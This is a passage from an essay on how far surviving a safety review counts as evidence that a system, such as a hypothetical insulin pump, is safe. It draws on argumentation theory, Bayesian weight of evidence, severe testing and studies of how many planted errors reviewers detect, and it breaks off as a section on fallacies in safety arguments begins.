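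Lumer also argues that the rules can silence the person who knows most, which Lumer calls a "muzzling of the informed". People must withdraw any claim they cannot defend from the shared starting points. Suppose the parties have agreed to use only certified test results. An engineer who has careful but uncertified records of the pump giving double doses would have to withdraw the claim that it is dangerous.

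David Botting, who defends pragma-dialectics from outside its Amsterdam school, concedes that the rule is too strict here and that people should be free to offer new premises. But in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth* (2010), he argues that consensus leads towards truth over many discussions, even though any one consensus may be wrong. Similarly, people are right to trust their eyes in general, even though they know they sometimes misperceive things. The gamblers carry their commitments from one discussion to the next, so if they also accept what they see, their failed predictions will eventually contradict their rule and they will have to give it up.

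Botting borrows part of this defence from Felix Kaufmann, a philosopher of science who debated Ernest Nagel in the 1940s. Kaufmann held that a scientific decision is correct or incorrect only relative to the rules that scientists accept at the time. Nagel objected that magic would then be as correct, by its own rules, as science. Kaufmann answered that people can compare sets of rules by how often their predictions come true, if both sides accept observation as a test. Nagel, still unsatisfied, imagined a patient who consults two doctors. Each reaches a conclusion that is correct by the rules that doctor happens to accept, which is little comfort to the patient. By Kaufmann's test, however, the patient could choose between the doctors by their records, if they had treated enough people.

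Lumer doubts that experience corrects people so readily. Most gamblers predict only that black has become more likely, not that it is certain, and refuting them might take thousands of trials. A rough calculation with a fair coin supports this. Suppose a gambler thinks that after five heads in a row the chance of tails rises to 60 per cent. Telling 60 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence would take about 100 tosses that follow such a run. Only one toss in 32 follows five heads, so the gambler would have to watch about 3,200 tosses and keep good records. People can also explain a failure away, as believers have done by calling a disaster a divine trial. Lumer credits scientific progress to good methods, which would be good whether or not anyone had agreed to them.

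Botting replies that people cannot ignore their senses indefinitely and remain rational. He also argues that Biro and Siegel's original objection does not establish that the rules are bad. They show that discussion by the rules can produce a bad result, but good rules can occasionally do so too. They would have to show that people who keep applying the rules do not get closer to the truth.

This is a fair point of logic, but it gives limited comfort in safety work because Botting's argument is about a long series of discussions, and patients depend on the result of one. The correction also depends on people noticing failures and surviving to discuss them. If a pump often gives double doses, hospitals will probably find out within months. But an aircraft fault that causes one crash in a hundred million flight hours could go unnoticed for years, even though that is ten times the rate the rules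 allow.

### The exchange of 2023 and 2024

Siegel reopened the dispute in 2023 with an essay on the meanings of "argument". The word can mean a set of propositions, some of which support another, the act of putting these forward, or an exchange between people. Siegel regards the set of propositions as basic, because an exchange in which nobody offers reasons is not an argument. He thinks pragma-dialecticians have a good account of exchanges but mistake it for an account of how well reasons support conclusions.

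Garssen (2023) replied in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines* that this misreads the theory. A claim that comes through a critical discussion has survived a test, which by no means makes it "justified". This matters to safety engineers because people commonly move from acceptance to justified belief when a case passes review, and a leading pragma-dialectician rejects that step.

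According to Garssen, parties who miss a flaw in the reasoning have reached only a "quasi-resolution" and have not really resolved their difference of opinion. He adds that somebody almost always discovers the flaw in hindsight or from outside the discussion. But if the parties share a false belief, Garssen regards the error as lying outside the theory of argument. He writes that the "book of universal and eternal truths has not yet been published", and says that people will often have to ask experts.

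Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, asks why anyone should then care whether a claim survives. An opponent could concede that it is tenable, answer "so what?", and go on rejecting it. Siegel thinks critical rationalists are in an even worse position, because Popper denied that good positive reasons exist. Suppose Agnes refutes Willem's claim. If no one can have a good reason for anything, Willem has no good reason to withdraw it. Likewise, a maker whose pump had failed every test would have no good reason to withdraw the claim that it is safe.

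Botting had earlier suggested a way out: treating acceptance as a practical attitude that does not require belief. People who accept a premise and see that a conclusion follows from it must then accept the conclusion too, whether or not they believe either. This fits safety work fairly well, since a hospital can act on a claim without believing it. But the hospital still needs a reason to accept that the pump is safe rather than that it is dangerous. If surviving criticism provides no such reason, it is unclear what a review contributes. If it provides some reason, Popper's strict position must be abandoned, and the strength of that reason presumably depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a fault.

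### A false dose limit

A hypothetical review of the pump shows where the two theories differ. The maker and the reviewer both assume that a single dose of up to ten units is safe for every patient. The maker proves that the software never computes a dose above ten units and concludes that no single dose will injure anyone. The reviewer asks hard questions about the proof and gets good answers. But small children also use the pump, and ten units could kill a child.

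A pragma-dialectician has no grounds to object to this discussion. The inference is valid, both parties accepted the starting point, and the reviewer tested everything that was open to question. The outcome isn't a quasi-resolution either, because nobody overlooked a flaw in the reasoning. Either party could have proposed a separate discussion of the limit, but neither doubted it.

On the epistemic view, whether the argument was good depends on where the figure of ten units came from. If the maker copied it from an older pump for adults and nobody checked it, the parties' belief in the limit was unjustified, so their argument did not justify its conclusion. Siegel and Biro could make this criticism even if the limit happened to be right.

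Suppose instead that the limit came from a large and careful trial that included children, but the results were misleading by bad luck. By Siegel and Biro's standard, the parties were justified in believing something false, and their argument was a good one. Lumer (2023), *Justifying the Epistemological Theory of Argumentation*, sets a stricter standard. An argument is valid in the full sense only if its premises are true, so this one fails however good the trial was. Nobody could have known this at the time of the review, though, so people could judge the argument a failure only after someone learned the facts.

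| What went wrong | Pragma-dialectics | Siegel and Biro | Lumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties relied on a false limit that nobody had checked. | No fault | Fault: unjustified premise | Fault: false premise |
| The parties relied on a false limit from a careful trial. | No fault | No fault | Fault: false premise |
| The limit was right, but the reviewer missed a fallacy. | Fault: quasi-resolution | Fault: poor support | Fault: invalid reasoning |

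The children are in equal danger whether the limit came from a careless copy or an unlucky trial. But after an accident, an investigator would want to know whether the parties should have known better, and only an epistemic standard can distinguish the two cases. Before an accident, the standard is harder to use. Brian Huss, whose argument Botting discusses, points out that it is useless to tell the gamblers to reason well, because they think they already do. It would also be useless to tell reviewers to start only from truths. But they could follow an instruction to write down the evidence for each starting point, even while they were mistaken about the limit. If the maker had copied the figure, the reviewers would have found no evidence for it to write down.

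### Whether the two theories are compatible

Siegel and Biro suggest that the theories may not conflict, because pragma-dialecticians judge how people conduct a discussion and epistemic theorists judge how well an argument supports its conclusion. An inspector could say, without contradiction, that the parties conducted the review of the pump properly but had no good grounds for their conclusion.

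Lumer disagrees. Pragma-dialecticians let the parties choose the rules by which they will defend their claims, whereas epistemic theorists require rules that lead to justified belief. The two camps also cannot divide the subject between them, because epistemic theorists have written their own rules for discussions, whose aim is a cooperative search for truth.

Both sides have a point. The theories are compatible when used to judge a finished review, but they can conflict when used to guide one in progress. When the maker and the reviewer agree on a limit that nobody has checked, a pragma-dialectician would let them proceed and an epistemic theorist would tell them to stop. A regulator could remove much of this conflict by allowing only independently checked evidence as a starting point. But the reason for this rule would be that checked evidence is more likely to be right, which is an epistemic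 reason.

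## When surviving criticism is evidence of safety

Hospitals treat an insulin pump that has passed a safety review as safer than one that nobody has examined. Elementary probability suggests that they often have good reason to, although strict followers of Popper would say they have none. It also suggests that anyone can work out the strength of that reason from three numbers, the most important of which is the detection rate, or how often the review catches an unsafe system.

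### From acceptance to belief

Suppose makers submit 1,000 pump designs for review, and 100 of them are unsafe. The reviewers catch 80 per cent of the unsafe designs, so 20 get through. They also wrongly reject 10 per cent of the 900 safe designs, perhaps because the makers could not repeat some tests in time, so 810 get through. Of the 830 accepted designs, 20 are unsafe, or 2.4 per cent. A hospital that knew nothing else about a pump could reasonably lower its estimate of the chance that the pump is unsafe from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent after learning that it passed review.

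In general, let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe before the review, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the rate at which reviewers wrongly reject sound cases. An unsafe system survives with probability 1 − *d* and a safe one with probability 1 − *f*. Bayes's theorem then gives:

P(unsafe, given survival) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line is the share of all systems that are unsafe and survive. The bottom line adds the share that are safe and survive. With *p* and *f* both at 10 per cent, the results for 1,000 pumps are:

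| Detection rate | Unsafe pumps accepted | Safe pumps accepted | Chance that an accepted pump is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 70 | 810 | 8.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10.0% |

In the last row the reviewers reject safe and unsafe pumps at the same rate, so surviving review is no evidence of safety. If they caught only 5 per cent of the unsafe pumps, survival would slightly raise the chance that a pump is unsafe, to 10.5 per cent. This could happen if polished documents impressed reviewers and the careless makers hired better writers.

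Surviving criticism is therefore evidence that a pump is safe only to the extent that an unsafe pump would probably have failed, and would have failed more often than a safe one. Approval from a panel that rejects 80 per cent of pumps is worthless if the panel rejects safe and unsafe pumps at the same rate. Likewise, a hospital learns nothing from good answers to all 200 of a panel's questions if the maker of an unsafe pump could have answered them just as well. Siegel and Biro's remark about Amsterdam's canals fails as a criticism for the same reason.

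The standard is also demanding. To reduce the danger from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in a single review, with *f* still at 10 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch about 92 per cent of unsafe pumps.

### Weighing the evidence

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the review, the odds that the pump is safe are 9 to 1. Surviving the review multiplies them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, when the detection rate is 80 per cent. The odds become 40.5 to 1, which gives the same 2.4 per cent chance that the pump is unsafe. This multiplier, usually called the Bayes factor, does not depend on *p*, so two people who disagree about how dangerous pumps generally are can still agree about how much the review should change their odds.

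Alan Turing used such factors in codebreaking in 1941. *Weight of Evidence*, a survey by I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing, defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added. Turing named the unit the "ban" and a tenth of it the "deciban". A deciban corresponds to a factor of about 5/4, and Good regards a deciban as roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

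Surviving criticism provides 6.5 decibans of evidence for safety when the panel detects 80 per cent of unsafe pumps, 1.1 when it detects 30 per cent, and none when it detects 10 per cent. Approval from the 30 per cent panel is therefore barely perceptible as evidence. Rejection by that panel is more informative, providing 4.8 decibans of evidence for danger, because it rejects unsafe pumps three times as often as safe ones (30 per cent against 10 per cent).

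Turing also noticed that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is always 1, which gives a check on the arithmetic. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, an unsafe pump has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, which multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5. It has an 80 per cent chance of being rejected, which multiplies them by 1/8. The average is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, so if people interpret a review's result correctly, the review on average helps or, at worst, does nothing.

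Two reviews at 80 per cent would together supply 13 decibans and cut the danger to about 0.5 per cent. But Good points out that the weights can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. A second panel that reads the same file and asks the same questions would miss most of the same faults, so its approval would add little.

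Safety engineers already use this measure on individual pieces of evidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use it to judge how well a test result distinguishes between a claim and its denial. One example is whether tests that exercised a specified share of a program's structure support the claim that the program contains no unreachable code. There is no obvious reason not to apply the measure to the review's verdict as well.

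Nobody knows *p*, *d* and *f* precisely for a new pump, so the numbers would be judgements, although experiments can measure detection rates. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious worries about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that ignored some of the uncertainty. Good thinks that jurors would find it easier to judge the ratio of two probabilities than to judge each one. A regulator could similarly ask how many times more likely a safe pump was to get through this review than an unsafe one. If the safe pump was hardly more likely to get through, a more precise estimate is unlikely to justify the approval.

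### Severe tests

Popper called a claim corroborated if it had passed a severe test, and insisted that the degree of corroboration is not a probability. According to Good, a dozen British codebreakers had taken this for granted eighteen years before Popper published it, and weight of evidence meets Popper's own requirements for a measure of corroboration. But according to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, Popper thought people would deceive themselves if they treated a formal measure as the degree of corroboration without considering how stringently anyone had tried to falsify the claim. He also denied that anyone could fully formalise how stringent those attempts were.

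Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, disagrees with some readers of Popper who think a sincere attempt to refute a claim is enough to make its survival count as evidence. The formula supports her. A panel of cardiologists might try hard to refute a claim about a pump's software and still have a detection rate near zero.

Mayo counts data as good evidence for a hypothesis only if the data agree with it and the hypothesis has passed a test that it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo (2004) applied the same idea to errors. When a test does not detect an error that it would very probably have detected if the error were present, this indicates that the error is absent. For a safety review, requiring that the hypothesis pass such a test is close to requiring a high detection rate.

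Severity does not include *p*, because Mayo wants to measure how well people have probed a claim, not how probable it is. If a review catches 99 per cent of unsafe pumps and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe ones, a pump it accepts from a maker with 10 per cent unsafe designs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe. If 90 per cent of the maker's designs are unsafe, the chance is about 9 per cent, even though both pumps passed an equally severe test. A patient choosing between the pumps needs these probabilities, but someone auditing the reviewers would want the severity, which does not depend on who made the pump.

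In 2025, Mayo criticized a method that scores a hypothesis by its Bayes factor against one rival. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers had defended this method as a way to capture severe testing. Mayo has two main objections, and both apply to safety reviews.

The rival hypothesis may leave out most of the ways in which the hypothesis being tested could be false. Seeing a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor for "90 per cent of swans are white" over that rival is infinite. Yet the observation hardly tests the 90 per cent claim, because the true figure could be 30 per cent. Similarly, one unharmed patient refutes the claim that a pump poisons everybody who wears it, but doesn't show that the pump is safe.

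The survival formula avoids this mistake by letting "unsafe" cover every kind of fatal flaw, but *d* is then an average, which can hide large differences in how often reviewers catch each kind. Suppose half of the 100 unsafe designs have a dosing fault, which reviewers catch 96 per cent of the time, and the other half contain a material that causes dangerous allergic reactions, which they catch 64 per cent of the time. The overall detection rate is 80 per cent, but of the 20 unsafe pumps that survive, 2 have the dosing fault and 18 have the bad material. A pump that survives has therefore passed a severe test of its dosing but a much milder test of its materials. A regulator who sees only the average would not know which of the two to investigate further.

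The other complaint is about selection. Researchers who try many analyses and publish the best one can find an impressive effect that isn't real, and Mayo objects that a Bayes factor may be the same whether or not they did this. A maker could similarly take a rejected pump to a second panel and then a third, and advertise only the pass. If the panels err independently and each detects 80 per cent of unsafe pumps, an unsafe pump has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of the three, while a safe pump is almost certain to pass at least one. Anyone who knows the maker's policy but hears only that the pump passed should put the probability that it is unsafe at about 5 per cent, twice the figure for a single review.

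A hospital that learned the system had failed two reviews before passing one should put the probability that it is safe at 61 per cent. Statisticians still disagree about whether the maker's plan to stop at the first pass matters once everyone knows all the results. A regulator can avoid most of that dispute by requiring the maker to disclose every review.

### Arguments from ignorance

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton held that it is often reasonable to argue that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, although logic textbooks have long warned against doing so. "No one found a fatal flaw, so there isn't one" looks like an argument of this kind. In the form Walton described, the arguer claims that people would know if the thing were true, observes that they don't, and provisionally concludes that it is false. The argument is only as good as the claim that people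 would know, which depends on how thoroughly they have searched.

In a well-known example from Irving Copi's 1953 logic textbook, the FBI investigates someone thoroughly and finds no sign of disloyalty. It would be odd to say that the investigators had learned nothing. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, go further and argue that if a person's source supplies evidence for a claim in nearly all the cases where the claim is true, and only in those, then having no good evidence for the claim is good evidence against it. They think Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, was wrong to answer critics of the Iraq war with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

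In the formula's terms, Pedersen and Kallestrup describe a review with *d* near 100 per cent and *f* near zero. Rumsfeld's slogan is exactly right only when *d* equals *f*. Most safety reviews presumably fall between these cases, so finding nothing is some evidence of safety but may not be much.

The burden of proof can make an argument from ignorance look stronger than it is. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, because the prosecution has the burden of proof, so the acquittal may be weak evidence of innocence. In a safety review, the maker has that burden. A maker who argues that the pump is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous is shifting the burden to the critics, and would have to show that somebody had looked hard enough to find any danger.

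### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who rely on a review did not take part in it. A hospital manager who buys pumps may reason that if the model had a fatal flaw, someone would have said so. Sanford Goldberg, an American philosopher, studied this kind of reasoning in a 2011 essay called "If that were true I would have heard about it by now". *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out his conditions using the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the rumour because the newspapers have not reported it. Goldberg lists five conditions for an inference like hers to be reliable enough for knowledge, and the manager's inference can be put to the same test:

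- Source existence: some person or group is disposed to report on such matters. For the pump, this might be a review panel or a regulator that publishes warnings.
- Reliable coverage: the source reliably uncovers and publicises facts of that kind. A panel that checks software but never materials does not cover allergic reactions.
- Sufficient interval: the source has had enough time to discover the fact and report it. A fault that appears only when the clocks change may take until autumn.
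- Silence: the person has in fact come across no such report.
- Receptivity: the person would have come across a report if there had been one. A manager whose warnings go to a disused email address fails this condition.

(Goldberg adds a further condition to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck.)

The manager can easily check that nobody has reported a flaw, but that silence is evidence of safety only if the other conditions hold. Those conditions also explain why detection rates may be lower than people expect. For a fatal flaw in a pump to be detected, somebody must look in the right place, recognise the flaw and report it, and the report must reach the manager. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, all four happen only 66 per cent of the time. With *p* and *f* at 10 per cent as before, there is still about a 4 per cent chance that a pump has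 a fatal flaw when the manager receives no report.

Goldberg's standard for justified belief differs from his standard for knowledge. A person who is properly sensitive to whether the conditions are likely to hold may be justified even when they fail. If Canada had declared war during an hour when the newspapers could not publish, Victoria's belief that it had not would be false but justified. By the same reasoning, a manager with good grounds to trust a regulator's warning system could justifiably believe that a dangerous pump was safe, but a manager who simply assumed that someone was checking would not be justified even if the pump were safe.

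The article on racial injustice also describes a case where the inference fails. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects this because he has not read it in the newspaper. The claim is true, but prejudice has made the newspaper unreliable on that subject, although it might be reliable about sport. Many people in the neighbourhood would have known the truth, but their knowledge did not reach Jim. The maintenance staff who knew about the Nimrod's fuel leaks were in a similar position, though the reasons may have been different. A source's general reputation therefore cannot replace checking whether it covers the flaw in question.

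### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has found a satisfactory rival. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this can be rational even without direct tests of the theory. Their result bears on safety because reviewers who find no fatal flaw also draw a conclusion from an unsuccessful search.

They ask whether a failed search for alternatives makes it more probable that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. They connect the two through the unknown number of alternatives that fit the existing data, satisfy the theoretical constraints and make different predictions. They also include the difficulty of the problem, which covers the scientists' cleverness and resources. They then make five assumptions:

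1. Once we know the number of alternatives, the failed search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes one less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes the theory strictly less likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search strictly less likely.

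These assumptions imply that a failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues prove this by comparing the possible numbers of alternatives in pairs. For each pair they multiply two differences: how much more likely the theory is to be adequate with the smaller number, and how much more likely the search is to fail with the smaller number. The third and fourth assumptions imply that neither difference is negative, so no product is negative. The fifth implies that at least one product is positive. The effect of the failed search on the theory's probability has the same sign as the weighted sum of these products, so it is positive. A second theorem allows for infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

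The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. An invented example shows how much the size can vary. Suppose a physicist thinks a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or three. The theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate if it has none and a 30 per cent chance if it has three, which makes 60 per cent overall. If there are three, a search has a 10 per cent chance of missing them all when the problem is easy and a 90 per cent chance when it is hard. The physicist thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard.

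When the search finds nothing, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 60 to 70 per cent, but the probability that the problem is hard rises proportionally more, from 50 to 63 per cent. If the physicist had known from the start that the problem was hard, the failed search would have raised the theory's probability only from 60 to just under 62 per cent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may do more to confirm that the problem is too complicated for current science than to confirm the theory.

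Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, rejects another part of the argument, its fourth assumption. He argues that scientists do not pick theories like lottery tickets, so it is unclear why a theory should become more probable merely because it has fewer rivals. Anyone who believes that it does has already accepted that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

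His counterexample is less persuasive. He imagines ten equally likely rival hypotheses, five of which imply some background hypothesis. Ruling out one of those five makes the background hypothesis less likely, and he takes this as a further reason to lower the probabilities of the other four. But ordinary conditioning already accounts for that. It raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses from 10 to 11.1 per cent and lowers the background hypothesis from 50 to 44 per cent, so also lowering the other four would count the same evidence twice.

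Tushar Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the theorem guarantees at most negligible confirmation, and that significant confirmation would require implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful field of research.

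Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, doubts that physicists ever really lack alternatives. Some undeveloped ideas usually exist, and "no alternatives" tends to mean that the community has judged them not good enough. Arguing from a lack of alternatives then restates and strengthens that consensus, when the field needs more work on the rival ideas. Reviewers could make the same mistake if they dismissed several half-formed worries about a pump and then cited the absence of serious objections as further evidence that it was safe.

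The argument becomes stronger and simpler when fatal flaws replace rival theories. A pump is safe only if it has no fatal flaws, so the fourth assumption is true by definition and van Basshuysen's objection to it no longer applies. The third assumption now implies that reviewers are at least as likely to reject an unsafe pump as a safe one, which means that *d* is no lower than *f* in the survival formula.

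The second assumption looks less plausible, because a complicated machine is likely both to have more flaws and to be harder to review. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem without this assumption. But it is still unclear how strong the evidence is. If unsafe pumps tend to be complicated, reviewers will catch fewer of them than their record on simple pumps suggests.

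Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that the argument is not significant on its own, because scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find the alternatives. He proposes to support it with the field's record. If similar theories without known rivals have usually passed later empirical tests, the scientists' limitations cannot explain that success. For instance, nearly all physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism before experimenters found a Higgs boson in 2012. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes a rule from Dawid's later work that at least two of his three arguments must support each other. The third argument applies when a theory built to solve one problem unexpectedly explains others.

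A regulator could likewise check how earlier pumps fared after the same panel accepted them. Their record would be good evidence about the next pump if it is of a similar kind, but weaker evidence about the panel's ability to detect unsafe pumps. Even if the panel detects only 30 per cent of unsafe pumps, 92 per cent of the pumps it accepts in the first example are safe, because most pumps were safe to begin with. The chance that 20 pumps accepted in a row by such a panel would all be safe is about one in five. Its members might then credit their own vigilance for a record that was mainly due to the makers' care. If the next maker were less careful, that record would be a poor guide to whether its pump was safe.

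### Other causes of silence

In the no-alternatives argument, a failed search has two possible causes. There may be little to find, or what is there may be hard to find. Learning that one cause was present makes the other less necessary to explain the failure. A regulator who hears that reviewers found nothing in a pump's file may become fairly confident in the pump. If the regulator then learns that the reviewers had one afternoon to read 2,000 pages, the regulator should lose much of that confidence, even though nobody has discovered anything new about the pump.

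Suppose reviewers would catch 80 per cent of unsafe pumps if they read the whole file, but have time for only three-eighths of it. If flaws are spread evenly through the file, and reviewers can find a flaw only by reading the relevant part, the detection rate falls to 30 per cent. Wrongful rejections would probably fall in proportion, to just under 4 per cent. An accepted pump would then have about a 7.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with 2.4 per cent after a full reading.

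Lack of access can be worse, because some flaws may then stay hidden however thorough the review is. Reviewers who never receive the sensor's source code may find almost none of the faults in it, even if they spend a long time on the other documents. Assessors see a system mostly through its developers' account, so they may not realise what is missing. A list of what reviewers asked for and did not get would help people interpret a lack of criticism.

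Incentives affect whether people report a problem once they have noticed it. A reviewer may depend on the maker for future work, and an engineer may fear losing a promotion. If half of those who find a fatal flaw keep quiet about it, a detection rate of 80 per cent falls to 40, and the chance that an accepted system has a fatal flaw rises from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent. Others may speak and be ignored because they are junior or work in maintenance rather than design.

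Some flaws would go unmentioned even if the reviewers had unlimited time, full access and independence, because nobody could have thought of them. It is easier to investigate whether reviewers missed flaws because they lacked time, access or independence. A regulator can ask how many hours they spent, what they were unable to see, who paid them, and what happened to the last person who raised an objection. Bad answers would weaken an approval, but they would be no reason to dismiss a flaw the reviewers found. The maker still has to fix a pump that repeats a dose when the clock goes back, even if the reviewer who noticed had only one afternoon and half the documents.

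## How many flaws a limited set of reviewers finds

A hospital that wants to know how far to trust a pump's approval needs to estimate the reviewers' detection rate. The obvious way is to plant flaws in a document, send it out for review and count how many the reviewers report. Medical editors have done this with hundreds of reviewers, and software engineers have done it on a smaller scale. There is little evidence about safety cases themselves, so most of the useful figures come from neighbouring fields.

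### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) tested whether reviewers do better work if they don't know who wrote a paper, or if they have to sign their reports. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), they took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking for signatures made a significant difference. Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, adds in an editorial, *Peer review* (1997), that nobody spotted more than five and that 16 per cent spotted none.

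Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent of the nine. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and likewise concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

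Individual reviewers also varied a lot. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, against an average of 2.58. A hospital that knows only the average for a pool of reviewers therefore knows rather little about the reviewer who read its pump's file.

These figures are rates per error, which can differ widely from a detection rate, the chance that a review stops an unsafe system. In the first experiment 84 per cent of the reviewers found at least one weakness, so if every weakness had been fatal, most of them would have had grounds to reject the paper. A pump with eight fatal flaws would probably fail its first review too. But the maker would then repair the two flaws the reviewer found and resubmit the pump with six. Once only one flaw is left, a reviewer who finds a quarter of all flaws has a 25 per cent chance of stopping the pump. If one pump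 in ten is unsafe to begin with, approval by such a reviewer barely lowers the chance that a pump is unsafe.

It is hard to say whether safety assessors would do better. They are professionals who may spend weeks on a case and can question the maker and commission their own analyses, while a journal's reviewer usually reads alone for a few hours. But a medical paper is a few pages long, and an attentive reader could have found every planted error in the text. A safety case can run to thousands of pages, and the fact that would refute it may be in a maintenance log that nobody attached. The reviewers in these experiments may also have noticed errors they did not report, so the true rate of noticing was probably somewhat higher, but noticing a fatal flaw does not make a system safer unless the assessor reports it.

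Some errors were much easier to find than others. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed that its authors had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. The error in the A320's specification was arguably of that kind, since the braking logic was sensible for most landings but failed in a crosswind.

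### Several teams, one document

*An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) tested N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect one document in parallel and pool their findings. The researchers gave nine independent teams the same description of what a piece of software had to do, injected with a known number of faults, and asked each team to find as many as possible. Single teams found a low proportion of the faults. Pooling their findings raised that proportion, and some classes of fault were harder to find than others. This experiment is closer to safety engineering than medical peer review is, because reviewers working from a faulty specification can approve a dangerous system without making any further mistake.

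Safety reviewers also depend on an existing list of hazards. A second team can test such a list by drawing up its own. In 2009 two teams from hospitals in the same English health service trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In an FMEA, a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily people would notice it. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the comparison. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams disagreed on the five most important failures, and the second team's total risk score was almost four times the first's.

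Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' lists with the 22 relevant incident reports in the trust's database from the preceding three years. The teams had foreseen the kinds of failure described in thirteen of them. Of the other nine, seven concerned omitted doses and two concerned prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

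Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran a similar comparison at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They held two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer working from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The first group spent two hours on a structured brainstorm and found 61 risks. The second spent six hours on a version of FMEA and found 72. Only 17 of the first group's risks fully matched risks on the second group's list, and another 11 partially matched.

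The second group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the first group's list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. Nine of the ten participants said afterwards that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, but their agreement seems to be poor evidence that it had.

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many risks are on neither. Zoologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. If the second workshop rediscovered about a third of the first one's risks, it probably found about a third of all the risks. Potts and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate a total of 190. Counting partial matches as half, the two workshops found about 110 between them, so both would have missed about 80.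 The same calculation for the antibiotics gives a total of about 145 failures, of which each team found roughly a third.

These estimates depend on judgements about when two risks are the same, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately on those judgements. The participants were also new to the methods and short of time, as nearly all of them complained, so experienced analysts with several weeks would presumably do better. But Potts and colleagues could check some of the omissions against other sources, and those are harder to attribute to these limitations. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, even though the clinic takes blood. Both said almost nothing about communication with family doctors, although earlier investigations had indicated that the worst risks lay at the boundaries between services. Both groups, ten people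 in all, had missed this problem because they worked from the same diagram, which covered only the tasks under the clinic's own control.

### Tests on safety arguments

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, one of the few studies that used real safety cases. Two of the researchers independently read three published cases and marked every piece of reasoning they thought was faulty.

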